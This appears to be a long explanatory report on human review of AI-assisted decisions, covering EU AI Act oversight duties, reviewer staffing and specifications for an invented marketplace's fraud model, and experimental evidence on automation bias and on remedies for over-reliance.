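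The mention of automation bias is unusual in a law about product design. Sterz and colleagues consider it out of place, since reviewers are also subject to other biases, exhaustion and lack of motivation. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine its legal implications and find a mismatch, because the provider must make awareness of the bias possible but the bias occurs at the deployer's workplace. A vendor can put a warning on the screen and explain it in the manual, but it can't stop a customer from giving each reviewer hundreds of cases a day. The duty also concerns only awareness, and a reviewer who knows about automation bias may still be affected by it.

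Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. "Support" could be read to include enough time, but time isn't mentioned. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months and tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists in decisions about them. Otherwise it can organise its staff as it likes. The Act is more precise about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where Article 14 generally requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

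None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring and managing workers. For AI built into products such as lifts or toys, the date is 2 August 2028, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission wanted the delay so that technical standards would be ready before the rules apply.

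### Which support and account systems are high-risk

Adding a human reviewer doesn't remove a system from the AI Act's high-risk list, although it can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that only a system's intended purpose determines whether Annex III covers it. A provider can claim an exemption for a system that performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or improves work that a person has already finished, but not if the system profiles people. The type and degree of human involvement can help show that a task is narrow, but requiring a person to take part isn't enough on its own to obtain the exemption.

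Ordinary customer support isn't on the list, so a system that drafts replies about refunds will normally fall outside it. In the draft's examples, a system can also handle complaints about a refused loan, or help applicants fill in a credit form, without being high-risk, as long as it takes no part in assessing their creditworthiness.

The Act classes a system as high-risk if its purpose is to assess a person's creditworthiness or establish a credit score, for example to decide whether someone can have a mortgage or a phone contract. Systems used to detect financial fraud are exempt. A bank's software that looks for forged income statements in loan applications is therefore exempt if fraud detection is its main purpose, even if the bank later uses its output to judge the applicant's credit. If its main purpose is to judge whether applicants will repay, adding a fraud check doesn't exempt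 it. Health and life insurance have no such exception, so a system that assesses applicants' risk remains high-risk even if it can also detect fraud.

The invented marketplace's fraud model doesn't need the exception, because it doesn't assess anyone's credit. But account suspension can be high-risk for another reason. Annex III includes systems used for decisions that affect the terms of a work-related relationship or end it, and the draft treats the permanent suspension of a platform worker's account much like a dismissal, even if the worker is nominally self-employed. Long or frequent suspensions may count too. In one example of a high-risk system, a tutoring platform suspends a tutor for a month if her performance score stays below four out of five for three weeks, and deactivates her account permanently if her ratings don't recover.

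A fraud model for drivers' accounts is harder to classify. A permanent suspension ends a driver's work on the platform, but the draft exempts systems that monitor workers purely to protect the company's property and assets. The seller's case is also uncertain, since she earns her living through the marketplace but may not have a work-related relationship with it. All of this is provisional because the guidelines are a draft, on which the European Commission took comments until July 2026.

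Many companies will therefore have no duty under Articles 14 and 26 for their support and account systems, even after December 2027. They can still use the articles as a checklist, and data protection law applies to their decisions either way.

### The cost of time

In the earlier example, the employee spent three minutes on each of the day's 1,000 flags. That may be enough to read a summary. A proper review, in which he opens the payment and delivery records and reads the seller's messages, might take 12 minutes. At that rate, reviewing all the flags would take 200 hours a day. If one person can do six hours of careful work a day, the company needs 34 reviewers. Ten reviewers would have 60 hours a day, or 3.6 minutes per flag.

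Even 34 reviewers would have little spare capacity. They can handle 1,020 cases a day, so if 1,100 are flagged in a day, 80 have to wait until the next. If 15% of the staff are on holiday, ill or in training at any time, the company has to employ 40 people to have 34 at work.

A company with ten reviewers could give about 236 cases the full 12 minutes and the other 764 one minute each. If the one-minute looks don't help decide which sellers need a full review, only about 24 of the 100 wrongly flagged sellers will get one. Software might choose the cases better, and Sterz and colleagues list such preselection among the things that can help a reviewer. But the reviewer would then depend on a second system to find the first one's mistakes.

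The company could instead raise the model's threshold so that it flags only 300 accounts a day, which ten people can review in full. The model would then miss more fraudsters, and whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much they would steal.

The time a reviewer needs depends on the question. In the EDPS's example, judging whether a photograph shows a traffic offence takes longer than checking that it shows someone driving. The EDPS asks for "appropriate and sufficient time" but gives no minimum. As a warning, it describes subcontracted social media moderators who must judge flagged material, including graphic violence and child abuse, within seconds and often without mental health support.

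### A model specification

A specification for the marketplace's account reviewer might read as follows. The figures are invented, and another company would need different ones.

1. The reviewer decides every recommendation to suspend a seller before the suspension takes effect. If software has already frozen a payout, a reviewer examines the freeze within four hours.
2. The reviewer may clear the account, suspend it, release all or part of the money, or ask the seller for an explanation. No manager may forbid clearances or limit their number. A reviewer who finds five wrong flags with the same apparent cause in one shift may halt automatic freezes of that kind until the duty manager has investigated.
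3. The reviewer sees the score, the main factors behind it and a list of the model's known weaknesses. He can open the seller's logins, payments, deliveries and support messages from the past year.
4. The reviewer can't search accounts outside his assigned cases, except those that the file links to the seller. Identity documents and full bank details stay hidden until he enters a reason for opening them. The software logs every record he opens.
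5. The reviewer plans on 12 minutes a case and may take longer. He passes a case to a senior reviewer if it involves more than €10,000, a legal question or a threat to someone's safety, or if he can't decide after 20 minutes.
6. The reviewer writes two sentences of reasons for every decision, whether or not he agrees with the model, and names the record that mattered most.
7. The reviewer's manager doesn't own the model and has no target for fraud losses, suspensions or cases per hour. Nobody uses a reviewer's rate of agreement with the model to set his pay or appraise him.
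8. If nobody has reviewed a case within 24 hours, the account stays open and the duty manager receives an alert. Any freeze on a payout lapses unless a senior reviewer renews it and gives reasons.

Limits on customer data conflict with the reviewer's need for evidence. He should be able to find a seller's message saying she was moving to Spain, for example, but he doesn't need to see her passport to do that. He will probably open a document when it matters if he only has to type a one-sentence reason and click, but he will decide without it if he has to wait a day for a manager's approval.

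Requiring reasons for every decision adds work, even when the model is right. Requiring them only when a reviewer overrides the model would save time but recreate the deterrent that Sterz and colleagues describe. At 1,000 cases a day, one minute of writing per case adds up to almost 17 hours, so the 12 minutes have to include this writing.

Separating the reviewer from the model's owner is meant to avoid what Sterz and colleagues call role conflict. In their example, an HR manager must both invite the best candidates to interview and correct unfairness in the system that ranks them. If correcting it means inviting candidates who look weaker on paper, the two duties conflict. A fraud manager whose bonus depends on lower losses has a similar problem when an honest seller looks suspicious.

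Separation also has drawbacks. Reviewers who never speak to the people who built the model may not learn when it changes, so the two groups need a regular way to exchange information. A separate team also works for the same company as the people it checks. The EDPS presents a proposal by Laux to rotate people out of oversight roles, among other safeguards, so that they don't come to share the interests of the institution they check. But with rotation, the marketplace would lose some of its most experienced reviewers.

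The last clause favours the seller, since an account stays open when the company falls behind. This will let some fraudsters keep trading. A company that can't accept that risk could keep suspected accounts frozen for longer, but then honest sellers would lose income because the company is short of staff.

### Who takes the blame

M. C. Elish's "moral crumple zone" is named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a company, the employee nearest the decision absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its designers.

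In a passage that the EDPS quotes, Elish says that people are bad at jumping into an emergency at the last minute, and gives an Air France crash as an example. The EDPS adds that the label "pilot error" often hides poor training, flawed procedures or badly designed controls. The marketplace employee's position is similar to the pilot's, though less dramatic. He has 3.6 minutes to correct a system he didn't design, and if he clears a fraudster, the record shows his name.

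Sterz and colleagues would hold an employee who reviews AI-assisted decisions morally responsible only if he had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. If his queue left him no time to open the file, he lacked epistemic access, and responsibility may lie with whoever set the size of the queue. Several people can also share responsibility. Sterz and colleagues warn against treating this account as a legal definition, so a court might still hold the employee liable.

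People who had no real choice also seem to feel less responsible. In an experiment on oversight, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt they knew less about the situation and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash than participants with a choice. This fits the philosophical account, but it concerns how participants saw their own part, and a manager or customer may see it differently.

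A specification can make each party responsible for what it controls. The company would answer for the model, its threshold and the number of reviewers, and each reviewer would answer for examining cases honestly. The specification can also require an investigation of the whole process after a serious error. The EDPS suggests that when a controller misses a critical alert, investigators should ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could manage, as well as why the controller failed to act.

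But a specification can also make the employee's position worse. Suppose it promises him full authority, thorough training and 12 minutes a case, but he gets only three minutes. After a bad decision, the company can point to the document as proof that he should have caught the error. He needs a record of the time he had for each case, and the right to return a case as unreviewed without penalty when that time was too short.

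## Automation bias and how often reviewers miss the machine's errors

Even with 12 minutes, the full file and a manager who doesn't mind overrides, the marketplace employee may confirm a wrong flag because the software recommended it. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output and to discount evidence against it or not look for any.

*Automation*, Linda Skitka's report to NASA on a series of experiments, describes two errors that result from automation bias. People make a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction from a machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine didn't detect it.

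A reviewer makes a commission error if he follows the model's recommendation to suspend an honest seller even though her delivery records show that buyers received their goods. He makes an omission error if he studies a login from abroad that the software highlighted but overlooks a string of complaints about counterfeit handbags that it didn't highlight. If the model never flags a fraudster, the error is the model's alone, because the reviewer never sees the account.

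An employee may make a commission error because he doesn't open the delivery records, because he opens them but decides that the model must be right anyway, or because he reads them without taking them in. A log of the records he opened would distinguish only the first cause from the other two.

### Similar behaviour with other causes

A bored reviewer who skims every file is complacent in the ordinary sense and will miss things whether or not a machine has made a recommendation. To separate this complacency from automation bias, an experimenter has to give people the same cases with and without the machine's recommendations.

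Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to an initial suggestion, whether it comes from a person or a machine. A colleague who writes "looks like fraud to me" might sway a reviewer as much as a model's score does. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be how people respond to advice from any source.

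Following an accurate tool can also be perfectly sensible. Suppose the employee knows nothing about a seller except that the model flagged her. The model is right nine times in ten, so he will make the fewest errors by confirming every flag. If he does have evidence, he can combine it with the flag:

odds that the seller is honest = (wrong flags ÷ right flags) × L,

where L is how many times likelier the evidence would be from an honest seller than from a fraudster. With 100 wrong flags and 900 right ones, L has to exceed 9 before she is more likely honest than not. A friendly message to customer support doesn't meet that standard, but a year of confirmed deliveries might. He shows automation bias only if he has such evidence, or could easily get it, and lets the flag decide anyway.

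People can also make the opposite error and reject good advice because a machine gave it, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which people turned against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperformed humans overall. An employee who catches several wrong fraud flags may start to distrust correct ones and clear fraudulent accounts.

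### The flight simulator experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) separated automation bias from complacency by comparing people who had a computer aid with people who didn't. In the study, 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, press a button when they passed certain points on a map, and respond when any of four gauges went into the red. Half also had a computer that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the computer could fail and that the other instruments were always right.

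Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a test in which each student faced 100 events, some with a computer's help and others without. The computer failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction at another six. Students with the computer missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the computer also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the instruments in front of them contradicted it, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

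Skitka's NASA report also gives average scores, and comparing those gives a less gloomy picture. The last figure in the third row is calculated from the others and doesn't appear in the report.

| Events | Correct with the computer | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the computer was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events where it gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
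| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

In the 1999 paper, students with the computer did better over all 100 events than students without it, but worse on the 12 events where the computer failed. They gave about six fewer correct responses on those 12 and about 11 more on the rest. The abstract says that people without the aid outperformed people with it, which is true of the 12 events but not overall.

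Whether the computer helps overall depends on how often it fails. At the rates in the table, students averaged about 0.13 more correct responses per event when it handled the event correctly, and about 0.52 fewer when it failed. If they had used it the same way however often it failed, it would have stopped helping overall once it failed at about one event in five. This is only a rough guide, because students would presumably have trusted a worse computer less.

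Skitka repeated the computer-aided task with 144 more students, who on average missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Both rates are somewhat lower than in the first experiment but still high.

Aviation Today describes a related test with professional pilots instead of students. The pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco and received a false message about an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them that there were five other indicators of a fire, but virtually all of them shut down the engine. Afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They knew the right rule but didn't apply it, so asking reviewers whether they check the machine's output may not reveal much about whether they do.

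### Radiologists with a wrong suggestion

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign each of 50 mammograms a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were right for the first 10, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

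| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still misread more than half of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious an image was, the closest equivalent to a wrong fraud flag.

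The gap between the columns reflects both the harm from wrong suggestions and the help from right ones, because Dratsch and colleagues compared ratings made with each. Sánchez adds that the system was simulated, that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 63% of the scans unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60% to 47%. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both times. With only 30 readings per group, this doesn't prove that very experienced readers are immune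 to automation bias, and the mammography results suggest they aren't.

Omission errors also occur in radiology. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which 10 breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, readers typically found 71% when working alone and 39% when using the AI. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but a missing prompt seems to have made readers less likely to find a cancer they could otherwise see.

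### Reviewers of job and loan applicants

Judging whether a seller is honest is more like deciding whom to hire or lend to than like reading a scan. In the recruitment and lending experiment by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues gave 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany advice from either a system designed to be fair or a generic one that discriminated. They followed both kinds of advice equally often, in about 55% of cases.

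The overseers in the experiment "largely ignored AI advice", according to the EU Policy Lab (2024), part of the Joint Research Centre, so they don't seem to have obeyed it blindly. They were more willing to accept recommendations that matched their own discriminatory preferences, and they particularly favoured candidates who resembled them. The EU Policy Lab (2025) later reported that the fair system reduced gender bias without eliminating it, so the advice must have had some influence.

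The professionals deferred selectively, but this didn't help the applicants. Suppose the marketplace's reviewer followed 55% of flags, whether they were right or wrong. He would wrongly confirm the flags on 55 of the 100 honest sellers and clear 405 of the 900 fraudsters, making 460 errors, compared with 100 if he had confirmed every flag. He would often overrule the machine, but his d′, the measure of how well he tells the two groups apart, would be zero.

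The professionals agreed with the two systems at equal rates, so having a professional in the process didn't filter out the discriminatory system's influence. This doesn't mean that they accepted good and bad recommendations at the same rate, because a system that discriminates overall can still make reasonable recommendations about many individual applicants.

### The emissions experiment

Beck and colleagues studied a more clerical kind of review. They asked 2,784 people in the United States, recruited through a website for paid online tasks, to check greenhouse gas figures in tables from company reports. Each screen showed a suggested figure for a particular year and type of emission, and the participant marked it correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote the suggestions but presented them as an AI system's. They scored the last seven of the ten tables, four of which came with a wrong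 figure.

People caught some kinds of errors far more often than others. They caught 82% of mistyped or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers copied from the wrong year or type of emission, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the rules about which emissions count. Each of these rates seems to come from very few tables, but the difference is large.

Overall, participants judged about two thirds of the suggestions correctly. Accepting every suggestion would have been correct 43% of the time, and rejecting every one would have been correct 57% of the time.

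These results don't directly measure automation bias, because everyone in the experiment saw a suggestion. Participants may have missed the rule-based errors because they trusted the AI, or because they didn't understand the rules and would have got those tables wrong on their own. One table supports the second explanation. Its suggested figure was correct, but seeing why required knowing how companies account for the electricity they buy. Only 21% of participants accepted the figure, whereas people who were simply deferring to the AI would have accepted it.

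Participants with a low opinion of AI were more accurate than those with a high opinion of it. They caught more wrong figures but also rejected more correct ones. Beck and colleagues didn't assign people their opinions, so something else about the sceptics could explain the result. Only 1,230 participants answered the survey on attitudes.

Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one, and this extra work led them to reject fewer. This supports Sterz and colleagues' worry about reviewers who must file a report after each override. But their accuracy was slightly higher than the other participants', 68% against 66%, because the extra work also deterred them from changing correct figures. The difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for who the participants were. In account enforcement, the same pattern would leave more honest sellers suspended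 and fewer fraudsters free, which the company may or may not want.

### Students, crowd workers and experts

Participants' lack of expertise may explain some of the disagreement between experiments. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared studies that found automation bias with studies that didn't. The four studies that didn't find it all had experts doing tasks from their own field. Three others also used experts on realistic tasks and found automation bias, but a much weaker form of it. In the remaining studies that found it, most participants were crowd workers doing tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend, and a few were people with relevant training doing work they would never normally do.

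Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants had no reason to check the AI properly. Crowd workers often earn more by finishing quickly, and nobody goes to prison or loses a benefit because of their answers. This is plausible, but the comparison rests on about a dozen studies, and Ziadeh and Knoche miscount by one how many of them found automation bias. The studies also differed in their tasks. Many of the crowd workers had to predict the future, which is difficult and may itself encourage reliance on a machine.

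Not all lay participants were careless. Those in Beck's experiment spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the later tables, longer than the researchers had expected, and a bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference. The task may have been too hard for some of them.

The studies of laypeople probably exaggerate how often a lawyer or an experienced fraud investigator would follow a wrong suggestion. They may be a better guide to how a new subcontracted reviewer with hundreds of cases to finish in a day would behave. That reviewer has no professional licence to lose and may work for an employer that rewards speed, as crowdsourcing websites do. Experiments with experts could make review look better than it is, since people who know that researchers are watching may take more care than usual.

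Account reviewers also face some conditions that increase reliance on AI. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on it more when a case involves many variables or conflicting evidence. For example, a seller's file might contain a new laptop, a foreign login and three years of satisfied customers. The reviewer has good reason to want help with such a file but can't easily check the AI's answer.

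### Whether the pair does better than either alone

An AI system can sometimes mislead its users and still improve their results overall. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with almost 106,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, where two radiologists read each image. Their reading workload fell by 44%. But the trial didn't test the AI without a radiologist, so it doesn't show how much the radiologists added.

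A company that has people review its model's decisions needs to compare the results with those of the model alone. In a trial of 50 physicians, also described by Sánchez, some could use the language model GPT-4 on difficult written cases and the others had only conventional resources. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others scored 74%, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

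Physicians using the model thus performed well below the model alone. The researchers suggested that physicians may have asked it poor questions, held on to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but they didn't test these explanations. If physicians were dismissing good advice, they were showing algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The trial was small, used written cases instead of patients and tested a model that is now several generations old.

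Later results with language models are mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance, and recent work that suggests larger gains when physicians have training or a workflow built around collaboration. But physicians don't reliably notice and correct the model's errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians answered alone and then again after seeing the model's response. When that response was biased, their second answers were often the same as their first or worse. They tended to rate these responses as neutral or poor, so many apparently sensed a problem. An unchanged answer could mean that a physician sensibly ignored the model, and the estimate of the effect is also extremely imprecise.

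Sánchez attributes the contrast between screening and diagnosis to the AI's output being much easier to check in screening. A radiologist can look at the spot the AI has marked, but a physician who wants to check a diagnosis has to redo most of the reasoning. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, AI should help a lawyer more when it marks a doubtful citation than when it drafts an argument, because she can look up the citation. A recommendation to suspend a seller is more like a diagnosis, since the employee has to weigh the whole file to check it.

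### Forty or eighty wrongful suspensions

In the invented marketplace, modest differences in how reviewers respond to the model affect the outcome for many sellers. Suppose two reviewers receive the same 1,000 flags, 100 of which are wrong, and one questions the flags fairly often while the other accepts most of them.

| | Often questions the model | Mostly follows the model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags reversed (of 100) | 60 | 20 |
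| Right flags reversed (of 900) | 45 | 9 |
| Honest sellers still suspended | 40 | 80 |
| Total errors | 85 | 89 |
| Share of suspensions that are wrong | 4.5% | 8.2% |
| Share of reversals that are right | 57% | 69% |

The reviewer who mostly follows the model leaves twice as many honest sellers suspended as the other reviewer, a difference of 40. He also clears 36 fewer fraudsters, so he makes only four more errors in total. The other reviewer's decisions are better overall unless the company considers a wrongful suspension less than 90% as bad as a missed fraudster.

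A manager who examined only the reversed decisions would prefer the wrong reviewer for this purpose. The reviewer who follows the model is right in 69% of his reversals, while the other is right in 57%. But the reviewer who follows the model also failed to help 80 honest sellers, and those cases don't appear among his reversals.

The reviewer who trusts the AI's recommendations and has stopped opening the files is, as expected, worse at telling honest sellers from fraudsters. On the standard signal detection model, his d′ is about 1.5, compared with about 1.9 for the reviewer who questions the AI. If he had the same skill and were only slower to clear sellers, he would reverse about three right flags while reversing 20 wrong ones, but he reverses nine right ones. Automation bias can therefore reduce a reviewer's skill as well as his willingness to disagree, and telling him to disagree more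 often would address only his willingness.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

If the company improves its model until only 10 flags in 1,000 are wrong, it will wrongly suspend far fewer sellers, but a reviewer will probably catch a smaller share of the wrong flags. Part of the reason is that, with 10 wrong flags and 990 right ones, a flagged seller is probably honest only if an honest seller is more than 99 times as likely as a dishonest one to produce the evidence. Confirmed deliveries that would have cleared her under the old model may no longer be enough.

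Take a reviewer with the d′ of about 2.12 from the earlier example, who knows how often the model errs and makes as few errors in total as possible:

| Wrong flags per 1,000 | Share of wrong flags the reviewer reverses |
|---|---|
| 100 | 51% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 1 | 1.4% |

This reviewer has no bias and never gets tired, but he lets nearly all the rare errors through because looking for them would mean clearing more fraudsters than honest sellers. If the company counts a wrongful suspension as ten times as bad as a missed fraudster, then when 10 in 1,000 flags are wrong, he should go back to reversing about half of them. He would then clear about five honest sellers and 16 fraudsters a day. Better evidence would also help, because it raises his d′.

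A reviewer who doesn't adjust when the model improves can do more harm than good. One reviewer in the earlier table cleared 80% of honest sellers and 10% of fraudsters. At the same rates with the improved model, he would clear 99 fraudsters and eight of the 10 honest sellers. He would make 101 errors, including the two honest sellers he didn't clear, while the model alone made 10.

Real reviewers also have to stay attentive. At 12 minutes a case, an employee reads about 30 files a day. With the original model, he sees about three wrong flags a day. If only one flag in 1,000 is wrong, he sees one roughly every 33 working days, after confirming about 1,000 correct flags in a row. He gets little practice at recognising errors and has more reason each day to expect none.

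It isn't clear how quickly people adapt to a machine's record. Beck and colleagues gave half of their participants three wrong suggestions at the start and the other half three correct ones, and this made no meaningful difference to how they judged the next seven. Three suggestions may be too few to change people's habits. Skitka's students thought 82% of the computer's instructions were correct, when 94% were, yet they still followed most of the wrong ones.

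The experiments provide little evidence about rare errors, because researchers need enough errors to measure. The computer in the flight simulator failed on 12 of 100 events, the mammography system on 12 of 40 images, and the emissions system on four of the seven scored tables. A company whose model makes one error in 1,000 cases can't assume that its reviewers would catch errors at the rates in these experiments, and the arithmetic suggests that they would catch a smaller share.

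## What reduces over-reliance on the machine

Most remedies for over-reliance try either to make reviewers weigh the evidence themselves or to help them judge when the machine is likely to be wrong, according to *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking. Neither kind has worked reliably. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, reports that several remedies made no difference or made matters worse.

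### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

If the marketplace employee reads the seller's file before he sees the recommendation to suspend her, he has his own view to compare with it. Researchers call a step that interrupts a quick judgement a cognitive forcing function. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) explains that the idea comes from medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists or consider an alternative diagnosis before accepting the obvious one.

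In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice. They showed 199 people recruited online photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a substitute. A simulated AI gave the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. In some versions of the task, people immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. In others, they had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before the suggestion appeared.

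| Found the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion at once | With a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| On all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing steps cut the share of wrong suggestions that people copied from 64% to 48%, but people still caught far fewer errors than they would have without AI. Deciding first was not detectably better than waiting 30 seconds. People rated the forcing versions as more complex. Those who enjoy thinking hard generally benefited more from them.

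Overall accuracy barely changed, so accuracy must have fallen on right suggestions as it rose on wrong ones. The averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67%. In the marketplace, where right flags outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, changes of the same size would mean clearing 19 more honest sellers and 45 more fraudsters. Those numbers can't be predicted from a nutrition quiz, but a forcing step may make reviewers more sceptical without making them much better at telling honest sellers from fraudsters.

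Later results are less encouraging. In the preprint *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American physicians worked through written cases based on real patients. Those who saw the opinion of a customised GPT-4 first scored 85%, and those who gave their own answer first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians using only conventional resources scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored about nine points higher than those who answered first. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group that used it, so there was less to gain from making physicians independent of it. But these are overall scores, and a physician could do well on them while missing many of the AI's mistakes.

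Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, cite a study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence in which none of three forcing steps reduced the AI's influence on the 373 participants. Having reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer is still a sensible default where the machine errs often and the reviewer has evidence it lacks. It is harder to justify where the machine is better at the task.

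### Explanations that make checking cheaper

In the meal experiment, everyone who saw a suggestion also saw an explanation of it, but those who saw both at once caught only 8% of the errors. A possible reason, given in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022), is that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain from it. If checking with the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task from scratch, the explanation gives them no new reason to check. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that in five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the problem without help.

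An explanation such as "unusual payout behaviour" does little to help the marketplace employee, because he must read the whole file to test it. He can check "Bank account changed at 18:40, 25 minutes after a login from a new device" in seconds if it comes with links to both records. But the links only help him check the facts the software cited, so he could still miss the seller's message about moving to Spain.

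Some professionals also over-rely on AI. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay participants on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and lay participants 75.5%. Both groups did better without AI suggestions. Highlighting parts of the text made no notable difference.

The wording may also matter. Poonsiriwong and colleagues mention an experiment in which people judged better when the system phrased its assessment as a question than when it gave a causal explanation. For example, "Does the new bank account belong to the seller?" gives the employee something to look up, while "suspicious change of bank account" already suggests an answer.

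### Confidence scores and withheld advice

A confidence score is meant to help reviewers decide which outputs to doubt. It can do this only if the score is lower when the machine is wrong and reviewers act on it. In one version of the meal experiment, a message showed the AI's confidence whenever it was low. People did not do detectably better with this message than with the explanation alone.

The company may get more from the score by using it to allocate review time. Suppose that the 200 flags with the lowest scores include 60 of the day's 100 wrong ones. Ten reviewers have a total of 60 hours a day, so they can give each of those 200 flags the full 12 minutes and still have 90 seconds for each of the other 800. Choosing 200 cases at random would give only about 20 wrongly flagged sellers a full review. But the 40 sellers whom the model wrongly flagged with high confidence are now worse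 off, because the reviewer sees a high score and has only 90 seconds to check the case.

The system could also give no advice in some cases. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues tested this with personal finance decisions in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026). Some participants got AI advice on every decision. Others got none on a random subset of decisions, and knew that the AI advised selectively. In this second group, people who considered themselves experts were more willing to accept the advice they got, apparently because they had less of it to reconcile with their own opinions. People who thought they knew little tended to accept it less often.

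All the advice in that experiment was sound, so accepting more of it was an improvement. The experiment doesn't show whether withholding advice in some cases helps reviewers catch bad recommendations, and it might make confident reviewers more likely to miss them. A fraud team that withholds the model's output in some cases should therefore check that its most experienced staff don't become too trusting of the output they do see.

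### Asking the model to argue, or researching its answer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two studies in which people checked a language model's answers in fields they didn't know. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The model was right three quarters of the time, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

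In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions alone and then again after questioning GPT-3.5. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. This group was right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the other group and 75% for the model alone. The arguments had no reliable overall benefit, but they did make people less deferential. On average, the odds people gave to the model's preferred answer rose about threefold with the arguments and fivefold without them. People who read the arguments were also right more often on the questions where the model was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison. However, the arguments made people's stated confidence match their accuracy less well.

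In 72 conversations, participants reached the right answer although the model had originally chosen the wrong one. In 40 of these, they had drawn out contradictions, worked out the answer by asking in different ways, or both. In another 20, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. Probing for contradictions is worth teaching, but it works only on a model that contradicts itself. If a fraud model always treats a move abroad as suspicious, asking it repeatedly won't change its answer.

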